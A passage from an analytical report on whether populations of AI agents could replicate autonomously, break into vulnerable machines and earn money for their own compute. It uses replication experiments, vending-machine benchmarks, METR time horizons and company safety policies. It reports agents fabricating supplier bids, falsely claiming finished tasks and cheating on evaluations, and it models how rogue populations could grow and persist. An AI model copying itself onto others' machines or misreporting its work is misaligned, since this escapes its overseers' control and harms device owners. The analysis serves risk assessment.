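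Combining this 69% with the 44% chance of taking control gives a little over three attempts per complete copy. That rate is still favorable for the agents, but it applies only to targets that can run the model. A network like this one could hold at most five complete copies, and the other members would depend on them. The population could lose many of those other members without much trouble, but it would stop running if it lost all five machines that run the model.

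### Small models on household devices

A population would have far more machines available if its model could run on cheap hardware. Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026 examined small models on internet-connected household devices, which often have poor security. A model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that the company tried, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

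Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the sequence. The Straits Times reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed it in the company's simplified tests. Because success rates multiply across steps, a small model can usually succeed at each step and still seldom finish the sequence. Even that low completion rate may be enough for a population to sustain itself.

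Press accounts don't give a success rate for the full sequence, but we can infer something about the rate Anthropic has in mind from the estimated doubling time. Gulf News describes a population that takes days to double. If doubling took three days, each agent would add a net 0.23 copies per day. An agent that made ten attempts a day would reach this with a success rate just 2.3 percentage points above its rate of fatal failures and other losses. At one attempt a day, the gap would have to be 23 points. So if attempts are quick, a population of unreliable agents could still double within days, as long as they rarely destroy themselves or get caught.

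Anthropic extrapolates that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that versions that carry their own weights will follow soon after. The company stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

### Fatal failures, the search for machines, and defenders

No experiment has measured the fatal failure rate, *d*. Palisade started every run from a prepared or saved state, which hides such failures. In the Toronto experiment, the effects of an agent's mistakes did carry over during the week, and Guan and colleagues several times saw an agent rewrite its own code after a failure. Such a rewrite can repair the agent or break it, and the published success rates don't show which happened.

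Testers need not run many attempts to measure *d* usefully, because they mainly need to know whether it is below *p*. For an agent with Palisade's third-stage success rate of 6.4%, 46 attempts without a fatal failure would show with 95% confidence that *d* is lower than *p*. At the first-stage rate of 19%, 15 such attempts would be enough. Testers would have to let each agent continue from the state its last attempt left it in and watch for later losses, such as an owner noticing the intrusion the next morning.

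The measured rates also leave out the search for suitable machines. Palisade named the target in the prompt. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one flaw that the agents could in principle exploit, and any machine could reach any other. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped to run the model is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. If one machine in a hundred were suitable, an agent with a 19% success rate on suitable machines would have to try about 520 machines per copy instead of five. The search would add little time if the agent could recognise and abandon an unsuitable machine within seconds, but if it spent 45 minutes on each, it would have to survive for 16 days to make one copy.

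The Palisade targets and the Toronto network also had no software to detect or stop the agents, and nobody was trying to remove them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario with something a little closer to a defender, an automated process that periodically shuts down some of the agent's services to free up resources. This tests whether an agent responds to the threat by copying itself, but not whether a population can keep replacing its members while people look for them, study how they got in and repair the machines they use.

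The longest of these experiments lasted seven days, and the Palisade chain less than three hours. In February 2026, before either result appeared, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that current systems couldn't combine the necessary capabilities over long periods in real environments. The later experiments showed that agents can now break in, copy themselves and start the next generation without help, which weakens the judgement about combining capabilities. They didn't test whether agents can do this over long periods in real environments. None of them produced a self-sustaining population, because the researchers provided the machines, the electricity and a network without opponents in each one.

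## Does paying for its own computers demand more reliability than copying itself?

The agents in these experiments ran on machines that someone else had paid for. A population that rents its machines has to earn the rent, and a failed job can cost much more than a failed copy. Suppose a job pays *V*, uses *c* in computing whether or not it succeeds, and costs the agent a further *L* if it fails. At a success rate of *p*, the average profit per job is

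$$pV - (1-p)L - c,$$

so the agent breaks even at

$$p = \frac{c+L}{V+L}.$$

The table gives this rate for a job that pays $50 and needs $2 of computing. The last column adds rent of $600 a month, spread over a hundred jobs.

| Loss if the job fails | Break-even success rate | Break-even success rate with rent |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 16% |
| $10 | 20% | 30% |
| $50 | 52% | 58% |
| $500 | 91% | 92% |
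| $5,000 | 99.0% | 99.2% |

Which intuition about reliability holds therefore depends on how much a failure costs. If failing costs nothing extra, the agent can fail at 24 jobs out of 25 and still cover its computing, though rent quadruples the success rate it needs. If each failure costs $500 in refunds or lost business, the agent needs more than ten successes for every failure, and rent barely changes the required rate.

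Copying usually demands less reliability. The 19% success rate from the first stage of Palisade's experiment is enough for a population to grow if each agent gets more than about five attempts. But an agent that succeeded at 19% of these $50 jobs would lose money, even if it paid no rent, if each failure cost it more than about $9.

The loss *L* includes future income the agent loses. If a bad result has a 1% chance of making a company close the agent's account, and the account would have earned another $50,000, that risk alone costs an average of $500 per failure. An agent therefore has to be more careful as its account becomes more valuable. This risk is small in a contest that pays for correct solutions, because a wrong entry usually wastes only the effort, but it is large when the agent handles a customer's money.

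An agent can also reduce its losses by checking its work. Suppose a failure costs $500 only if the agent delivers the bad result, and the agent recognises and withholds 90% of its bad results without discarding any good ones. The average loss per failure falls to $50, and the break-even rate falls from 91% to 52%. If the agent catches 99%, the break-even rate falls to 13%.

An agent that only breaks even can't pay for copies of itself, though, and Wijk's threshold requires replicas that start with roughly the resources their parent had. If each copy needs $500 and an agent attempts 200 jobs in its life, it has to set aside $2.50 per job it attempts to replace itself. For an agent that pays rent and loses nothing extra when it fails, this raises the required success rate from 16% to 21%.

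### Pooling income

An agent that makes money on average can still go broke through bad luck. Before computing costs, an agent that gains $50 from each success, loses $500 from each failure, and succeeds 95% of the time makes an average of $22.50 per job. But if it starts with $500, it has a 25% chance of eventually running out of money, because a failure on the first job, or two failures soon afterwards, can wipe it out.

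If ten such agents kept separate accounts, two or three would fail this way. If they pooled their $5,000, the chance that the fund ever ran out would be less than one in 10,000. But pooling can't save a business that loses money on average. At a success rate of 90%, these agents lose an average of $5 per job, so a shared fund of any size would eventually run out.

A few good earners can also support many poor ones, as long as total income exceeds total cost. Suppose a hundred agents cost $100 a month each, ten of them earn $1,200 a month, and the rest earn nothing. The group takes in $12,000 a month and spends $10,000. With only eight earners, it would take in $9,600 and shrink. But even when the group can support the ninety that earn nothing, doing so takes $9,000 a month that could pay for copies of the earners. Supporting them makes sense only if they were unlucky and may earn later, or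 if they do something else useful, such as setting up new copies.

The agents also need a way to move the money. The simulated file-sharing servers described earlier passed their remaining funds to healthier servers before they expired. A single joint account would be simpler, but one closure would affect every agent. If a hundred agents with $50,000 each in future earnings shared an account, and each failure had a 1% chance of closing it, a failure would cost the group $50,000 on average instead of $500. The break-even rate for a $50 job would rise to 99.9%.

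### Upkeep

A profitable agent can still disappear because it loses a password or forgets to renew a lease. An agent that has to pay a bill every week and succeeds 99% of the time lasts 100 weeks on average and has a 59% chance of surviving a year. At 90%, it lasts 10 weeks on average and has a 0.4% chance of surviving a year.

A population can sustain itself even if its agents are not nearly perfect at paying for their computers. Upkeep mistakes are one more kind of fatal failure in the ratio *p*/*d*, and agents that last only ten weeks can sustain a population if they leave more than one copy in that time. The demand for near-perfect reliability applies to individual agents, since a later success can't make up for a fatal mistake. The requirement for the population becomes severe when many agents depend on the same bill or password.

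Suppliers often allow a grace period for late payment, which helps with random lapses. If an agent forgets to pay on half of all days, and each day is independent, it has only a 0.1% chance of missing every day of a ten-day grace period, but an agent that is stuck or has misunderstood its situation will miss all ten.

### A simulated vending machine

Business tests can reveal this kind of breakdown because they keep going after a mistake. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a test of agents that operate vending machines, many other tests end once a task or transaction is complete, whereas a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards.

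In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent researched products, ordered them by email and set prices, while a second program simulated the physical work of restocking. An agent went bankrupt if it couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run, with no human help.

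Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A human who had never seen the task ended a single five-hour session with $844. Each model's results varied widely. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and it increased its net worth in only three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. If five agents pooled their money, Sonnet would have been the better choice, because its total gain was about four times as large. If each agent had to survive alone, o3-mini might have been better, although five runs are too few to be sure.

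Net worth also overstates what these agents could spend on servers, because it includes unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't restock the machine. It also misread the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee. No Sonnet run ended with a net worth below $476, so the business still had nearly all its starting value when the agent gave up, and the ten-day allowance made no difference. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, which suggests that more memory wouldn't have prevented them.

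According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score counts only the cash at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. That is about five times Sonnet's average on the easier version, but 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

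The average alone doesn't show how many agents would have survived. It could come from five runs that each ended near $11,000, or from four that ended with $500 and one that ended with about $54,000. A population that pooled its money could tolerate either pattern, but if the agents kept separate accounts, the second would leave four out of five with nothing to spend on copies.

Copies that sell the same products would also compete with one another. TechFeed reports a round in which three models ran rival machines at the same location. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, over a third less than its average when it ran alone. One round is weak evidence of how large this effect is, but a growing population would have to keep finding new customers as well as new machines.

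Some of the simulated income might not be achievable with real suppliers. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids. A real supplier who noticed could refuse further orders, which would raise *L*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but one case can't establish that honesty reduced its income.

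### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the experiment into the company's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to anyone who pressed it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. With no humans around, an agent could have lost all its income through that one error. Anthropic thought better instructions and business tools could fix many of the mistakes.

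The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. The profit figures combine all the locations, so a profit in one city may have offset a loss in another.

The newer models probably helped, but changes to the scaffold also made mistakes less likely or less expensive. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering, which protected it from customers who changed their minds. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counted among the most effective changes.

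Adding a second agent as a manager worked less well. The manager reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It used the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. An agent that uses a copy of itself as an auditor may get little protection from its own typical mistakes.

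Both phases depended on people. In the second, the agents could not make payments themselves, so a human checked each purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers. In one case the agents were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that US law forbids it. Anthropic judged that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

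Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Customers who want to cheat an agent can find a weakness and use it repeatedly, so its success rate with friendly customers doesn't reliably predict its losses to hostile ones.

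### Who pays for the computing?

Reports of AI-run businesses often give sales figures, which are easy to mistake for evidence of self-sufficiency. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales. When an agent asked for help with orders or restocking, the company provided it for a fee. The fee makes the trial more realistic, but the total is the company's own figure and measures sales rather than profit.

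The businesses have since become more ambitious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a move to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, and Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, adds radio stations. To support its agent, such a business must pay for goods, premises, human labour and computing without money from its founders. An agent that runs a popular cafe at a loss is further from supporting itself than one that makes a profit of a few dollars a day from a website.

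Vending-Bench 2 charges agents for computing. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, agents pay $100 per million output tokens and a run takes 60 to 100 million tokens, so the bill would be at most about $10,000. Opus 5 gained an average of $10,682, so it could have paid the bill even if the charge hadn't already been deducted from its reported balance.

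This is limited evidence in favour of self-funding agents, because both the customers and the bill were simulated. Andon Labs supplied the real computers, so the agent never had to find a provider, keep its account in good standing or move when a lease ended.

### Has consistency improved as fast as average success?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how dependably 15 models behave. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton team gave each one 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

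$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents can judge their own work, rose only slightly in 24 months while average success climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and no task lasted more than ten minutes, so it can't show how the same agents would manage a business for a month.

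An agent's average success rate can rise a lot without any change in its consistency. If it improves from 20% to 80% on every task, its consistency score is 0.36 both before and after. That improvement cuts the average number of attempts it needs to copy itself from five to 1.25. But if it must pay a bill every week to survive, its average lifespan rises only from about nine days to five weeks. This kind of progress would therefore make copying feasible well before agents could dependably pay for their own computers.

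The gap between capability and reliability must narrow as an agent's average success rate approaches 100%, because an agent that nearly always succeeds is also consistent. At an average of 95%, the consistency score must be at least 0.81. This partly supports the objection that reliability will follow from capability, but the average may have to be very high before that happens.

For paid work, the severity of mistakes may matter more than their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in customer service, but the newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The researchers kept these results out of the overall reliability score so that averaging wouldn't hide rare disasters. The cost of trusting agents with money could therefore be falling, through a lower *L*, even while their overall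 score hardly changes.

They were worse at telling which of their results were wrong. On the customer-service tasks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so. To withhold 90% of their failures, most of these agents would also have had to withhold about 90% of their good work. At that rate, an agent paid $50 per delivered job would average less than $5 per attempt.

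## How much does the required success rate change the remaining skill gap?

A self-sustaining population of agents also seems further away if it needs a higher success rate. An agent might already complete a difficult job once in a hundred tries and still be years from completing it 99 times in a hundred. We can roughly estimate that gap in years using METR's time horizons, which show how quickly the tasks that agents can complete are getting longer.

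### What METR measures

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and estimates each task's length from the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task lengths, called time horizons, where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled newcomer to the project two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone.

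Agents don't need a one-year time horizon to sustain a population for a year. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If agents keep a population going by repeating jobs that would each take a human a day, the relevant measure is their success rate on day-long tasks.

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They don't test whether an agent can earn its rent or stay on good terms with a supplier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving, and found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR observed that agents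 able to solve hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates below that limit are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates are imprecise partly because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged suite.

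The horizons used here come from the task suites METR used before its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

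Estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double range from three to seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that since 2019 the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, and several later estimates are close to four months. Estimates of the doubling time seem more dependable than estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

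### From success rates to calendar time

The half-life model assumes a constant hazard, so an agent that completes 69-minute tasks half the time completes one-minute tasks 99% of the time. To complete the 69-minute tasks 99% of the time, it would need a horizon 69 times as long. That takes about six doublings, or two years at four months per doubling. Ord made the same kind of conversion in 2025, using a seven-month doubling time. The dates in the table are relative to when agents reach 50% on a task of a given length.

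| Required success rate | Longest task for an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 hours | 11 months earlier | 19 months earlier |
| 10% | 33 hours | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 7 months later | 11 months later |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 24 months later | 43 months later |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 38 months later | 66 months later |

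Accepting a 1% success rate instead of requiring 99% makes the longest feasible task about 458 times longer, which is nearly nine doublings. Two forecasters who differ only on this requirement would therefore disagree about the date by about three years if task length doubles every four months, or five years if it doubles every seven. At four months per doubling, relaxing the requirement from 99% to 50% brings the date forward by two years, and relaxing it further to 1% adds only another 11 months.

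Faster progress would shorten all these gaps. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR report, which found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. If horizons everywhere went from doubling every four months to growing 1.9 times as fast, the three-year gap would fall to about 19 months. However, the finding covers one company and an index of benchmark scores, which need not change at the same pace as horizons.

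### How well does the constant hazard fit?

Newer models, like those in METR's original study, exceed the 3.1-fold ratio between the two horizons that a constant hazard implies:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 30 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old task set) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

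Opus 4.5 is the extreme case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so most of its advantage was on longer tasks. Part of the ratio may come from how METR fits its curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and METR (2026) cautions that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that, for AI systems, tasks that take a human 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. A small change in success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon a long way within that range, where three of the four values in the table lie.

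Data from real work also conflict with a constant hazard. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention. If the hazard were constant, they should have completed about 21% of assignments twice as long, but they completed 35%.

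A forecaster who extrapolates from success rates of 50% and 80% to 1% or 99% has to choose a curve, and the result depends heavily on which one. This table uses the two measured values for Opus 4.5. The constant-hazard curve uses only the 50% value, while the other two curves pass through both. METR uses the logistic curve.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 7 seconds |
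| 1% horizon | 32 hours | 250 hours | 12,500 hours |
| 1% horizon divided by 99% horizon | 458 | 370,000 | 6.7 million |
| Time between them at 4 months per doubling | 3 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |

The extrapolation that Opus 4.5 could do 12,500 hours of human work one time in a hundred isn't credible, because METR's original tasks took at most 16 hours and the data don't constrain the curve at such long durations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the measured pairs suggest that three years is too low an estimate for METR's mix of tasks as a whole.

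For a single task the correction may go the other way, and a population has to repeat one particular job. Zhao cites fits by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated how much shorter the 50% horizon becomes if four runs must all succeed. Under a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, but in METR's data it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so demanding four successes rules out fewer tasks than one would expect. In Zhao's model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and a factor of 2.36, or about $4^{0.62}$, means that the 458-fold range for any one kind of task shrinks to

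$$458^{0.62} \approx 45.$$

That is five and a half doublings, or 22 months at four months each. An agent's success rate at copying itself could then climb from 1% to 99% in under two years, although a curve fitted to all of METR's tasks would imply six years or more. The calculation assumes that a long task is a short one that continues, and METR's data can't test that assumption.

The difference between benchmarks and ordinary work could shift the dates by about as much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Some of the gap may be error in the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured the newest models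 directly.

### The same skills under two standards

The required rate also changes which skills appear to be missing. An evaluator might count a skill as present once it works 1% of the time, or only once it works 99% of the time. The first five rows below give OpenAI's 2026 figures for its own research work, as TechRadar reports them. The last row comes from METR's November update, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The final column assumes a constant hazard and four months per doubling.

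| Skill | Success rate | At least 1%? | At least 99%? | Time until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | present | missing | 18 months |
| Communication | 69% | present | missing | 21 months |
| Analysis | 58% | present | missing | 23 months |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | present | missing | 26 months |
| Writing software that runs models for users | 25% | present | missing | 28 months |
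| Designing a useful AI evaluation | none succeeded | missing | missing | unknown |

The tolerant evaluator finds one skill gap, while the strict evaluator finds six. The strict evaluator also sees little difference between the best and worst of the first five skills, because 79% and 25% are only ten months of progress apart. These are research skills, and a population would need a different list. The fifth skill is the closest to setting up a copy, although an agent copying itself can install existing software instead of writing its own.

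A 1% standard is too lenient if an attempt needs several skills in a row. Five skills that each work 1% of the time would all succeed in only one of every ten billion attempts. To succeed in 1% of complete attempts, an agent needs a success rate of about 40% on each of the five. The first five skills in the table would meet that standard, with a combined success rate of 3.4%, even though one of them is at 25%. If the agent can save its progress and recognise each success, 1% per skill may be enough, since it would need about 500 tries at individual skills instead of ten billion complete attempts.

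The strict standard gets harder to meet in the same way. An agent that must complete all five skills 99% of the time needs a 99.8% success rate on each.

### Gaps that more attempts don't close

At a success rate of one in a million and ten minutes per attempt, one agent would need 19 years on average to succeed once, and a thousand agents working in parallel would need about a week. But if every supplier an agent could reach required customers to appear in person, its success rate would be zero however many times it tried.

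METR's results suggest that such gaps are common near an agent's horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tolerant evaluator and a strict one would clearly disagree only about the feasibility of the tasks with mixed results. They would have disagreed about every task if all had a true success rate near 50%. The share of tasks that the agent can complete only some of the time is probably larger than a third, because a task it completes 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of producing six failures in six attempts.

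METR also calculated the 50% horizon of a composite agent that does as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. This is a generous estimate of what variety and repetition can add, because it picks the best agent for each task after the results are known. Even so, the composite would fail at about half of ten-hour tasks.

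A success rate near zero can rise quickly if the only problem is that the task is too long. Under a constant hazard, each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate with its square root. A task with a one-in-a-million chance of success today would reach 0.1% after one doubling, 3% after two and 18% after three. At four months per doubling, that would take a year. Longer software horizons may not bring the same gains when an agent fails for another reason, such as lacking the judgement to design a useful evaluation.

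## Why do evaluators and skeptics set different requirements?

Suppose an agent sets up a working copy of itself in one attempt out of twenty. An evaluator might report that it can replicate, and a skeptic might reply that it nearly always fails. Both are correct, but they have different purposes. The evaluator wants to know whether a company can safely assume that the agent couldn't sustain a population. A company that assumes this wrongly may release the model without enough protection, so the evaluator looks for rare successes. The skeptic wants to predict what will happen, so they ask what would keep working while people try to stop it.

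### What a failed test can show

AISI designed RepliBench for the evaluator's purpose. Its results can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, here because it lacks an ability it would need to replicate. AISI therefore relies on failures as evidence and doesn't treat passing every test as proof that a model can replicate.

A failure is convincing only if the test is easy to pass, which is a good reason to give each model ten tries. But an agent that succeeds often enough to sustain a population can still fail all ten. An agent with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of doing so.

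Evaluators and skeptics also disagree about which failures count. In AISI's tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. AISI warns that this could distort its measurements, because a model that avoids a task may still be able to do it. Someone predicting a population's fate would count these as ordinary failures, since agents that skip steps leave fewer copies.

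Every model failed the benchmark's simulated identity check. This kind of result helps a safety case most, because models that lack even one component can't replicate if replication depends on it. But the argument doesn't apply to agents that can get computers without passing such a check. The result also may not last, since AISI expected scores on the check to rise substantially as models got better at generating images.

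### METR's upper bound

METR adds a forecast to this kind of argument. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create a risk of "rogue replication", its term for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and avoid being shut down. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR checked that GPT-5 wasn't hiding its abilities by having another AI system review the model's reasoning and by getting OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about it (*Progress Report*, 2025).

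When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later and checked whether more generous scoring would change the result.

| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven apparently faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Successful cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both of these changes | about 5 h 15 min |
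| Standard scoring, with very fast progress until April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper limit that METR adopted | 20 h |

The estimate for April 2026 uses a growth rate at the top of the plausible range and allows for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It also depends on statements from OpenAI that METR didn't independently verify, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

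METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication, but didn't say how many hours would be enough. It wrote that agents trying to evade law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations". At a 20-hour horizon, agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer longer than 20 hours. One of METR's examples was setting up a system that keeps a language model running when hardware fails, which is close to what a population would need to maintain its copies. METR also expected the horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter as long as the horizon for 50% success.

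METR therefore compared a generous estimate of what agents can do with a demanding estimate of what they would need. The generous estimate reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability, but the demanding one increases it. A cautious safety argument would have to establish how often agents could fail and still sustain a population, and neither a success rate below 50% nor a few failed trials would show that. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each of two tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, but five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

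The better support for METR's conclusion is its observation that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. If a mistake in those settings also makes an agent lose its machine or its account, the agent can't make up for it by trying again.

The upper limit soon became less reassuring. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, longer than METR's worst-case estimate for OpenAI's models in April. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, so this doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI. But METR couldn't reliably tell whether the horizon was above 20 hours, so an argument based on the upper limit no longer covers the strongest models. METR's expectation of poor reliability held up better, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

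### How company thresholds changed

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary commitment to strengthen its protections as its models became more capable. One trigger was early signs that a model could replicate autonomously. Anthropic defined these signs as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

Anthropic's 50% mark was an early warning, and the company didn't present it as the success rate a population would need. A model could average 50% across the tasks and still always fail some of them. Even a model that completed each task half the time would get through five in a row only about 3% of the time. One reader objected that the wording defined an ability by a test result, so a model would lack the ability by definition if Anthropic tested it poorly. Anthropic also noted that its tasks assumed nobody would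 intervene to stop the model, and that this limited the risk significantly.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger protections faster, but would no longer apply them automatically. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that replication ability at the level it had first considered didn't call for the stronger protections.

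Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the checkpoint as the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It mentions replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. It doesn't specify a success rate, and the rate required can change the date of reaching such a checkpoint by years.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and replication is not among its four new thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It explained that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that it couldn't yet specify which tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. These reasons apply to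 the whole policy and don't explain why replication is missing. None of the later revisions that Anthropic (2026) had logged by May mentions restoring it, although the company continued to study replication, as its October experiments show.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously grouped replication with self-improvement under "model autonomy", but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the two. Self-improvement became a "tracked" category, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards, while replication became a "research" category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold.

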